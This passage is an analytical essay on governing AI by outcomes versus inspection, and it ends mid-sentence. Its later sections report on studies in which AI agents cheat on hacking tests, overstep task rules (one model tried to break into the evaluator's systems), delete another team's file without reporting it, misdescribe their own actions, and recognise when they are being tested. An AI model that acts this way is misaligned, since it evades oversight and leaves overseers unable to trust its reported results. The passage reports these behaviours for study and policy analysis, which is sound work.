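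Suppose the regulator punishes the lender whenever the risky model meets a bad economy. If the penalty turns the lender's profit into a loss of 6, then without a warning the lender expects 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 6 = 2 from the risky model and 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3 from the cautious one. It therefore always chooses the cautious model, and the public loses the extra credit in good times. A milder fine that only cancels the profit works better. The risky model then earns an expected 4 without a warning and nothing with one, so the lender chooses it only when there is no warning, as the regulator wants.

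The next table compares this regime with others. In the table, *c* is the cost of one inspection. The figures for the moderate fine follow from the same payoffs.

| Regime | Lender's expected profit | Expected public benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 4 | 2 |
| Cautious model compulsory | 2.5 | 2 |
| Heavy fine for a bad result | 2.5 | 2 |
| Moderate fine for a bad result | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Inspection of every model before use | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c* |
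| Inspection only after a bad result | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c*/4 |

With the moderate fine, the public does as well as it would if inspection were free, and nobody has to inspect the model. This is close to the strongest case for paying for results, but it depends on the regulator setting a fine that leaves the lender with between a loss of 3 and a profit of 1. Under a harsher fine the lender is always cautious, and under a milder one it always takes the risk.

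The lender must also be able to pay a large enough fine. Suppose the warning were less reliable, and the economy turned out well in 40 per cent of cases despite it. With the fine that cancels its profit, a lender that has seen the warning would expect 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 from the risky model and 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 from the cautious one, so it would ignore the warning. A larger fine would deter it, but a lender close to bankruptcy may be unable to pay one.

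Inspecting only after a bad result avoids some of these problems. The regulator checks whether the lender had a warning and punishes it only if it did. A lender that expects this will heed the warnings, so the regulator needs to inspect only a quarter of the time. American discrimination law has often worked in a similar way. If an employer's screening test selects men at a higher rate than women, the gap triggers a review of whether the employer had a business justification for the test.

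The inspection doesn't have to be thorough. Gillis and colleagues include a third, imprecise model that neither side wants, and the regulator only needs a description that separates the risky model from the other two. A description that separated the imprecise model instead might capture more of how the models behave in general, but it would be no use to her.

According to Gillis and colleagues, judging a model by its results may be enough if the training data closely resemble the conditions in which it will be used and the penalties are effective. Results then depend mostly on the lender's choices. The more conditions can change between training and use, the more a regulator gains from examining the model itself.

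### What a partial inspection achieved

Blattner and colleagues consider a regulator who sees only a short summary of a lender's scores, and ask what she should look for in it. She can either require a simple model or allow a complex one and specify how it is summarised.

To illustrate the choice with a smaller example, suppose applicants differ only in whether they have defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home, and all four combinations are equally common. The regulator fears a downturn and wants the lender to score people with a home credit line 10 points lower than it otherwise would.

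| Past default | Home credit line | Lender's score | Regulator's preferred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 90 | 90 |
| No | Yes | 94 | 84 |
| Yes | No | 60 | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 70 |

If she insists on a model with one variable, the best choice is past default. People without a past default score 87 and people with one score 65. From her point of view, the scores are wrong by 3 points for half the applicants and by 5 for the rest.

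Suppose she instead allows the complex model but sets two average scores, one for people with a home credit line and one for people without. The average for those with one must fall from 87 to 77, so the lender takes 10 points off each of their scores. Every score is then exactly what she wanted.

But she has to choose the right summary. Past default explains more of the variation in the lender's scores, so a general-purpose explanation tool would select it. If she dictated the averages for people with and without a past default, the lender would take 5 points off everyone's score. Every score would then be wrong by 5, which is a worse result than the simple model gives.

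The complex model does better with the right summary because the disagreement is easier to describe than the regulator's preferred scores, as their theorem requires. If the two sides disagreed about many unusual combinations of facts, no short summary would capture the disagreement, and the regulator might do better to insist on a simple model.

Sometimes the user and the developer of a model disagree only about which people matter most. A hospital, for example, may care about its own patients, while the vendor trained its diagnostic program on a different population. A fully flexible model needs no correction in this case, because both sides want the most accurate prediction for each patient. But a simple model has to compromise between different kinds of patient, and the vendor's compromise may not suit the hospital.

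The next table gives fuller results from Blattner and colleagues' test on credit files. The "general" summary uses the five variables that best track repayment, and the "targeted" summary uses the five that best track membership of an ethnic minority. Gaps are in percentage points, and scores are predicted chances of repayment.

| Model | Gap in approvals | Gap in average score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
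| Lender's complex model, unregulated | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Lender's simple model | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Regulator's preferred simple model | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |

In their introduction, Blattner and colleagues write that a very simple model reduced the gap in approvals *by* only 1.0 point, and they kept this sentence in their May 2024 revision. In their results, the gap fell *to* 1.0 point with the regulator's simple model and to 1.8 with the lender's. Simple models therefore did much better on fairness than the introduction suggests, and the main advantage of the regulated complex models is that they predict more accurately.

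The targeted summary almost closed the gap in approvals, but the average scores of the two groups still differed by 4.0 points. If the bank also used the scores to set interest rates, members of the minority would probably still pay more. A regulator who measured only approvals would not have noticed the remaining difference in scores.

The two summaries worked differently because they used different facts. The general one consisted mostly of signs of past trouble, such as late payments and debts sent to collectors. The targeted one also included a person's average credit card limit and whether they tended to pay off their balance. Blattner and colleagues suggest that these additional facts reflect how people use credit and who has had access to it, and so may be closer to the causes of the inequality.

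Partial inspection achieved less in their simulated downturn. With a targeted summary, the share of eventual defaulters whom the lender approved fell only from 65 to 63 per cent, and even the regulator's ideal model would have approved 62 per cent. The correction also made the model less accurate in good times, raising its squared error from 0.093 to 0.125.

These results support allowing complex models under partial, targeted inspection, but not oversight by outcomes alone, because the regulator examines and changes the model before anyone applies for a loan and never waits to see who repays. Blattner and colleagues think fining banks for excess defaults could help, but they expect the best regime to combine such fines with inspection, because outcomes often arrive late and depend partly on luck.

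### Systems with too many uses to measure

A credit model is used for one task, so a regulator can list the results that matter. Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, argue that such a list is unrealistic for AI in general. People use the same language model for research, coding and drafting, and each use can go wrong in its own way. Coglianese and Crum cite a database of over 1,000 AI risks and conclude that harmful outputs will often be too numerous or too hard to define for a performance standard, or "practically impossible for any outside regulator to monitor".

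In a related work, *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum extend the objection to liability, which also runs into problems of monitoring and enforcement. Someone has to notice a harm and prove what caused it. A London coroner, for example, found that social media had contributed to the death of a 14-year-old girl to whom several platforms had recommended material about self-harm. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that the precise cause can be difficult to determine in any individual case.

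They would rather make companies keep their AI on a "leash", their term for management-based regulation. A company would have to document what its system is for, identify how it might fail and whom it might harm, test it, act on the findings, and continually repeat the process. Auditors or regulators could inspect the plan and the records. The European Union's AI Act already requires continuous risk management of this kind for high-risk systems.

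Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona one night in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. Coglianese and Crum suggest an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. A limit on deaths per million miles would have revealed the problem only after she died.

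Coglianese and Crum also cite evidence from other industries. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness declined after food producers had to plan for hazards. They accept that good results are never guaranteed. Researchers could establish these declines only because they could count emissions and illnesses. If nobody can measure the harm AI does, it will be hard to tell whether a company's plan is preventing any of it or just generating paperwork.

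One reply is that regulators can set standards for each use instead of for the model. Coglianese and Crum themselves accept performance tests for narrow tasks, and think an AI-assisted braking system should pass the same test as any other brakes. If a bank uses a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants, its default rate and approval gap are as easy to measure as before. Standards for each use don't help with uses that nobody declares, such as private conversations in which people ask a chatbot about their symptoms.

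Liability also lets a victim sue over a failure that neither the regulator nor the company had thought of, an advantage the objection overlooks. Liability works best when the victim knows that an AI system was involved and the company can afford to pay.

Management-based regulation leaves the company to decide which risks to look for, and its interests may differ from the public's. The regulator can reject a bad plan only if she knows which risks it has missed, and she may know no more about them than she did when she was trying to write a performance standard. Coglianese and Crum would make the requirements stricter for systems that are more dangerous or have caused trouble before, which again requires tracking results.

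Coglianese and Crum accept that the two approaches can work together. They would allow a fixed rule for a well-understood risk, such as one requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when someone asks how to harm themselves. They also favour a compulsory central system for reporting incidents, so that companies and regulators can trace recurring faults. The regulator could then inspect the plans of companies with bad records first, much as Gillis and colleagues' regulator inspects lenders only after a bad result. But people will report an incident only if they recognise that something has gone wrong.

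## Which outcomes can be judged without knowing how they were produced

The argument for governing by outcomes assumes that overseers can observe whether they got the results they wanted. They can do this for a few outcomes without knowing anything about the system, but judging others requires knowing a good deal about their causes. A driver whose brakes fail knows at once that something has gone wrong, while residents of a district that slowly loses its shops may never learn that a bank's credit model was involved.

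### Answers that are easy to check

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two large primes, from a list that the encryption company RSA published in 1991 as a challenge. Lu joked that he had used pencil and paper. Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that he had used Devin, Cognition's coding agent. Hall had wrongly guessed, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that Lu tested primes at random, apparently without AI. Anyone could check the answer without knowing the method, by dividing RSA-260 by Lu's number and seeing that there was no remainder.

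Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a 270-digit number with the help of the company's Claude model. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of 30 graphics chips running for a year (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints both factors in full. Each has 135 digits, and a person could check them by hand with about 18,000 single-digit multiplications.

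Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone factoring 8,051 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on would succeed only at the 23rd prime, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, because the checker doesn't have to rule out the wrong answers. Some answers are harder to check. A courier can easily check that a delivery route is under 500 kilometres long, but may have no quick way to check that it is the shortest possible.

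Even a perfect check establishes only the result being checked. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the smallest size now recommended, would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. The estimate assumes that nobody has found a much better algorithm. A bank that wanted to know whether its encryption was still safe would therefore have needed to find out how Lu factored RSA-260.

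### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematicians can now check many proofs almost mechanically. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes a theorem and then a proof made of small steps. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether the proof came from a professor or from an AI system that nobody understands.

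On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a proof of this kind, found by one of its unreleased models. It concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. The standard method, from 1965, takes about N log N operations for N samples, and nobody had known whether the logarithm was necessary. The model proved that the minimum is about N√(log N), apart from an arbitrarily small extra power of the logarithm. For a million samples, ignoring constants, this cuts the number of operations per sample from roughly 20 to between 4 and 5.

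*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes how a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the formal proof within a day of its release. The build took about four hours on an Apple computer. Ikesan found no unfinished steps or added assumptions, and when Ikesan changed the exponent in the theorem from 1/2 to 1/3, the checker rejected the proof. Ikesan did not need to understand the mathematics or the model that produced it to run these checks.

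Somebody still has to understand the theorem's statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

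If a mistake in the code made the theorem false, people would discover it, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous. If the code accidentally required a, b and c to be equal and greater than zero, the statement would be true, a beginner could prove it, and Lean would accept the proof.

A reader also has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem claimed in the paper. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. For one of them, a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary.

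Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Fourier statement is much shorter. In it, a gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, and complexity is measured by the smallest number of gates needed. An expert who reads this will notice that it leaves out the time a real computer spends moving data. Someone who read only that OpenAI had beaten the standard method might expect faster hospital scanners, but Maier thinks very little will change in practice.

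Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that a Lean proof does not certify the written proof it accompanies. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean may change the argument until it passes Lean's check. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Such a mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement is right, but it matters a great deal to someone who hopes to learn from the paper why the theorem is true.

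Many mathematicians do hope for that. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) reports spending two weeks on another of OpenAI's results and understanding only a small fraction of it. The result improves on an algorithm that Harvey had helped to invent. Harvey would have been much more confident in the result with a Lean proof, provided that an expert, perhaps a human one, had checked the definitions and the main statement.

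STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their own results. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and the organisers feared talks by authors who could not answer basic questions. Each submission for 2027 therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author explains the ideas behind the proof. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. Authors may use AI, but each can appear on at most five papers. The previous two conferences had about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 shows 1,665 for STOC.

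The organisers want these rules mainly so that people at the conference can discuss why a result matters and what to try next. A reviewer could check that a formal proof is correct without any video. A correct proof can also contain more than its owner realises. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI overlooked the answer to another old problem in its own paper on matrix multiplication, and that two outside mathematicians found it. A field that wants to build on a theorem probably needs to understand it, even if an overseer who wants only a true theorem does not.

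### Counting failures

Few systems supply a proof with their results. If a system does the same job many times, however, an overseer can count how often it fails. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

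(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, an overseer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. This means that if the rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20. To lower the limit to one in a million, she needs about three million clean trials. A single failure among them raises the limit to about 4.7 in three million, and she would then need about 1.7 million more clean trials to bring it back to one in a million.

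*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. The public test AdvBench consists of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses them all probably gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.57 per cent of such requests. If people made a million such requests a day, the model could still give up to 5,700 harmful answers daily.

Kaur nevertheless defends such tests against critics who think them almost worthless. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 request in 100 or 1 in 200. A clean run of 520 requests, with no harmful answers, is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. But if the possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower one, so it hardly helps distinguish them.

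The rule of three also depends on several assumptions that the record itself cannot confirm:

- The trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of ten requests are worth far fewer than a thousand trials.
- Someone would have noticed each failure.
- The system has not changed since the tests.
- The conditions of use match the conditions of testing.

The assumption that test conditions match the conditions of use causes the most trouble. Suppose a self-driving car completes three million test journeys without a crash, but only 300 of them were in snow. The record supports an upper limit of one crash in a million journeys if the car will meet snow equally rarely in use. For a buyer in northern Norway, the relevant limit is closer to one in 100. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that developers often start with test cases that do not match the conditions of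 use. The assumption may also fail if the system can recognise a test.

An overseer may also need to know something about the task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that must complete four steps in sequence before it can do something dangerous, such as acquiring resources for itself. Testers start it ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 times. The testers want to be 97.5 per cent confident that the agent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the task in real use.

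The test record supports this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. The limit is lower in the second case because four successes can be spread among ten attempts in 210 ways, but can fall in a row in only seven. The testers can't tell from the 40 failures whether the agent will keep its progress in use. The test also doesn't rule out that the agent will be better at each step in use than it was under test.

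Some understanding can also replace a huge number of trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that must fail no more than once in a billion runs. Testing alone would take about three billion clean runs. Suppose an engineer can prove, by reasoning about the code, that the program never fails on 99.9 per cent of its inputs. The failure rate on the remaining inputs then has to be below one in a million, and about three million clean runs on those inputs would be enough. So far this works better for ordinary code than for large neural networks, which are much harder to reason about.

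### When the evidence comes too late

The trials in these examples are inexpensive, and a failed one does little damage. Suppose instead that an AI system runs chemical plants, and that a mistake could release a gas that kills thousands of people. The public might tolerate one release per 100,000 years of operation at a single plant. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 plant-years without a release to establish that the system meets this standard, or 3,000 years with 100 plants. If the true rate were one release per 1,000 plant-years, the 100 plants would have a release every ten years on average, and the regulator would learn the rate from releases that killed people.

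Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in the 1950s, shows that harm can be irreversible by the time anyone detects it. Many women took the drug for morning sickness. By the time doctors connected it with severe birth defects in 1961, it had harmed roughly 10,000 babies. Governments withdrew it, which protected later children but did nothing for those already born. Similarly, a fine may persuade a company to be careful, but it can't reverse the harm that triggers it.

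Engineers deal with such risks by breaking them into parts. Suppose gas can escape only if a valve sticks and a backup then fails to close. If no valve sticks in 300 plant-years and no backup fails in 3,000 tests, the valve probably sticks less than once in 100 plant-years and the backup probably fails less than once in 1,000 tests. Multiplying these limits gives the required 1 in 100,000 with well over 95 per cent confidence, because if the combined rate were higher, there would be less than a 1 in 400 chance of seeing no failures in either record. With 100 plants, this would take three years, instead of the 3,000 needed if engineers counted only gas escapes.

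But the engineers have to know that a release requires both the valve and the backup to fail, and that no single cause, such as a power cut, would disable both at once. They are relying on knowledge of the mechanism, although they need to know only how the plant can fail, not how the AI system makes decisions.

Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about dangerous requests to AI models. If testers can run 100,000 requests and are comparing a harm rate below about 1.4 per 100,000 with half that rate, even a test with no harmful results cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate. Kaur does not claim to know whether any particular harm, such as help with making biological weapons, is this rare. For any harm that is, developers need another kind of evidence.

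One option is to test the model with attacks designed to make it behave unsafely. An attack that succeeds 90 per cent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 per cent of the time against a safe one can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary requests, because a single failed attack makes the odds that the model is safe nine times higher. But the tester has to know both percentages, and would probably find it hard to design such an attack without knowing anything about how the model works.

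### When the cause is unclear

From about 1940, American doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, doctors in Boston described eight young women with a rare cancer of the vagina and found that the mothers of seven had taken the drug. The harm took 15 to 20 years to appear, and was found in the patients' daughters. A one-year trial would have missed it however many women took part. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that researchers who find no recorded harm ask how long the patients were studied and how thoroughly anyone looked for it.

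The Boston doctors could identify the cause because this cancer hardly ever occurs in young women, so a handful of cases stood out. If DES had instead made heart attacks 10 per cent more common among the daughters at age 60, people might well never have noticed, because heart attacks have many causes and few people know what their mothers took.

Incident reports don't reliably show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Regulatory guidance on medicines advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

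The credit model's effect on a district is as hard to measure as the imaginary heart attacks. Suppose a bank starts using the model, and over the next ten years the number of small businesses in the district falls from 200 to 170. In a similar district where no bank used the model, the number fell from 200 to 180. The model may explain why the first district lost ten more businesses. But if a factory also closed there, and that alone destroyed 15 businesses, then the model saved five.

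The regulator can count the businesses without any theory. To decide whether to fine the bank or congratulate it, she has to estimate what would have happened without the model, which requires knowing what else affects businesses in the district. A randomised trial could avoid this difficulty, but it would need many districts and ten years. So outcome-based oversight requires some causal knowledge here, but it is about the world outside the model rather than the model's internal workings.

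### When people disagree about what is good

People sometimes agree on what a system's outcomes are but disagree about whether they are good. Suppose two programs have each allocated 1,000 donated livers. The first program's patients gained 12,000 years of life in total, but only 50 of the livers went to people over 60. The second program's patients gained 11,000 years, and 200 livers went to people over 60. Doctors, patients and regulators who accept all four figures may still disagree about which program is better, because some will want to save as many years of life as possible and others will think that an older patient has an equal claim to treatment.

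Neither more data nor a complete explanation of how the programs work would settle this, though an explanation might still change people's minds. If the first program turned out to pass over older patients because their records were more often incomplete, many of its defenders would probably withdraw their support, but those who think only the number of years matters would not.

### The case for validation

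In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should focus less on whether AI systems can be explained and more on validation, their term for checking whether outputs are reliable, consistent and robust.

1. Explanations of complex models are often unreliable, and a misleading explanation can make people trust a wrong answer.
2. Making a complex model explainable can be expensive, and can make it less accurate.
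3. Regulators can test a system's outputs without understanding how it produces them.
4. Regulators should therefore make validation a central requirement, before and after a system goes into use, and demand explanations where these are worth their cost.

They sort systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. Simple formulas for managing stock are often both. A deep learning system may be valid but opaque, and they would allow it even in medicine or finance, with independent audits and liability for failures. They would allow an explainable system that nobody has validated only in controlled trials. A system that is neither might have to be banned.

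The case for oversight by outcomes is strong where people can check the outcomes directly or count them in large numbers. If a tool for reading X-rays has been right on 100,000 varied cases that resemble those it will be used on, an unreliable explanation adds little. The case is much weaker for rare disasters, because validating a system against them could take thousands of years, and for delayed effects, because a validator has to know what caused them. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel themselves call for research into how far anyone can assess validity in systems that change.

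Their scheme also treats validity as something a system either has or lacks, but a system can be valid for one outcome and untested for another. A bank can validate its credit model's predictions of default within two years by checking whether thousands of borrowers repaid. It can't validate the model's effect on a district in the same way. A certificate that called the model "valid" without naming the outcome would encourage people to trust it for both.

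Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel say that validation should have a "normative" dimension, covering fairness and legal compliance. They don't explain how this would work where people disagree about what is fair. A validator could confirm that a liver program gives at least 15 per cent of organs to people over 60, but somebody else would have to decide whether 15 per cent was the right figure.

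## When the overseen system satisfies the measure and misses the purpose

A regulator can choose a sensible outcome, measure it accurately and still not get what she wanted. The companies she regulates know what she measures, and they may find a way to score well that does little for her purpose.

### Engines, cars and walls

In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited how much nitrogen oxide, an ingredient of smog, heavy truck engines could emit. Its laboratory test averaged each engine's emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The engines passed, but after a truck had been on the open road for a while, its computer adjusted the engine for power and fuel economy, which increased emissions. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*,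 by Coglianese and Nash, puts the excess at more than a million tons, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued in 1998. The manufacturers disputed that they had installed "defeat devices" but agreed to pay $83 million, then the agency's largest settlement.

For nearly seven years, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected laboratory tests and kept emissions within the limit until the test ended. On the road, the cars emitted around 40 times the limit. The scandal led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company.

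Volkswagen was caught cheating on emissions tests because its cars were tested on the road, not because anyone read its software. A small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road, where they polluted far more than they had in the laboratory. The road tests did not reveal why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted to the cheating software in September 2015, only after regulators had run further tests and threatened not to approve its new models.

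This supports judging by results, because people who knew nothing about the code exposed the fraud by measuring the same outcome somewhere else. But the discovery took years, and regulators could not tell fraud from a fault by the measurements alone. American law expressly forbids defeat devices, so they also had to establish what the software did.

New Zealand's building rules specified results, such as keeping out water, and let builders choose the methods. Many builders adopted wall designs that let in rain and could not dry out. They didn't need to rig a test, because the walls looked sound to an inspector. The Regulatory Review reports that the rules' approach contributed to a health and financial crisis involving up to nearly 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings. The regulators had chosen the right outcome, but inspectors had to approve each building before anyone could see whether it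 would stay dry.

### Goodhart's law and the task nobody measures

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People usually quote a later version, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Laboratory emissions were a good guide to road emissions as long as nobody designed engines to exploit the difference between the laboratory and the road. Once passing the laboratory test was worth a lot of money, manufacturers had a reason to find designs that emitted little during the test but a lot on the road.

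Goodhart's law causes trouble when improving the measure is easier than achieving the purpose. Some targets don't have this problem. For example, nobody can produce a number that divides RSA-260, other than 1 and RSA-260 itself, without having found a factor, however large the prize.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a related problem in 1991, in which an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. Suppose a teacher spends 10 hours a week preparing lessons and is happy to do this for her salary. She can divide the time between arithmetic, which the school tests, and writing, which it doesn't. Pupils need both, so let the benefit to them be *a* × *w*, where *a* is the hours she spends on arithmetic and *w* the hours on writing. If she works more or less than 10 hours in total, the inconvenience to her is equivalent to losing (*a* + *w* − 10)² pounds.

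The school now offers a bonus for arithmetic results that works out at £4 for each hour she spends on the subject. She chooses her hours to maximise

4a − (a + w − 10)²

An hour on writing tires her as much as an hour on arithmetic but earns no bonus, so she stops preparing writing lessons. She spends 12 hours on arithmetic, because beyond that the extra bonus isn't worth the inconvenience.

| Pay | Hours on arithmetic | Hours on writing | Benefit to pupils |
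|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Salary and £4 an hour for arithmetic | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Salary and £4 an hour for both | 6 | 6 | 36 |

In the first and last rows, the teacher has no financial reason to prefer either subject, so she divides her time equally, as the school asks. In the middle row, she spends more than twice as long on arithmetic as she did when paid only a salary, and her pupils get nothing of value by this measure. A bonus of just 20p an hour would do almost as much damage, since she would work 10.1 hours, all on arithmetic.

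Real teachers care about their pupils, so the change would be less abrupt. But the model explains why a principal who cannot measure an important task may do better to offer weak rewards, or none, for the tasks she can measure. Holmström's earlier theorem implies that a regulator should base penalties on all the evidence that bears on a company's conduct. The later model shows why she should also consider conduct that leaves no evidence. It applies when the tasks compete for time or money. If preparing arithmetic lessons also made it easier to prepare writing lessons, a bonus for arithmetic could improve both.

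Measuring the neglected task is better still, as the last row shows, but somebody has to realise that it matters. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* gives the example of American airbags. The original test used dummies the size of an average man, and manufacturers designed airbags that protected men of that size. The same airbags killed children and small adults in minor accidents. Regulators who relied on the test learned of the danger from these deaths, and later required dummies of several sizes. An engineer who considered how hard an airbag has to push to stop a grown man might have foreseen the danger.

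### AI agents that pass without solving the task

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the agent's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent can score highly without doing the task, training may strengthen that shortcut. The score works like the teacher's bonus, but the agent has no equivalent of the teacher's salary to make other work worthwhile.

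The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked for such shortcuts in its tests of hacking ability. In each test, the model has to break into a simulated computer environment and find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers, under rules that limit what it may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as pursuing a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI used another language model to read the full record of each attempt and identify any cheating, and the researchers compared its verdicts with examples they had found by hand. They treat their figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases.

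Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested cheated. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. A configuration error made one test impossible to solve. The model taking it eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

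A flag looks the same however the model obtained it, so counting flags would not have revealed the cheating. AISI had to examine the steps that led to each flag, which is process-based oversight, although nobody needed to interpret the models' internal activity. Asking the models was no substitute, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took the action anyway.

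*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, measured how much cheating can distort a score. It gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so the pass rate overstated their ability by about 60 per cent. An earlier audit by the American standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of the records from a well-known set of hacking tasks.

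The strictest instructions, which listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The instructions made four models cheat more, and the kind of cheating also changed.

Agents also take shortcuts in ordinary work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this, but the job would have counted as a success if measured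 by free space.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models cheat at very different rates, so the rate seems to depend a good deal on how a developer trains each model. AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can reduce cheating. But a low rate in 25 scenarios is reassuring about everyday work only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

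### When the system can recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, since tests often contain clues such as implausible names or convenient temptations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

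A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that does believe it might behave no worse in real use. The figure would also mean less if the model suspected a test just as often in ordinary work, because it could not then treat the two differently. But if a model can tell tests from ordinary work, its test record is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

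Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model is safe and never misbehaves, or unsafe and misbehaves in 1 case in 100. She runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If an unsafe model could not recognise tests, the chance of so clean a record would be

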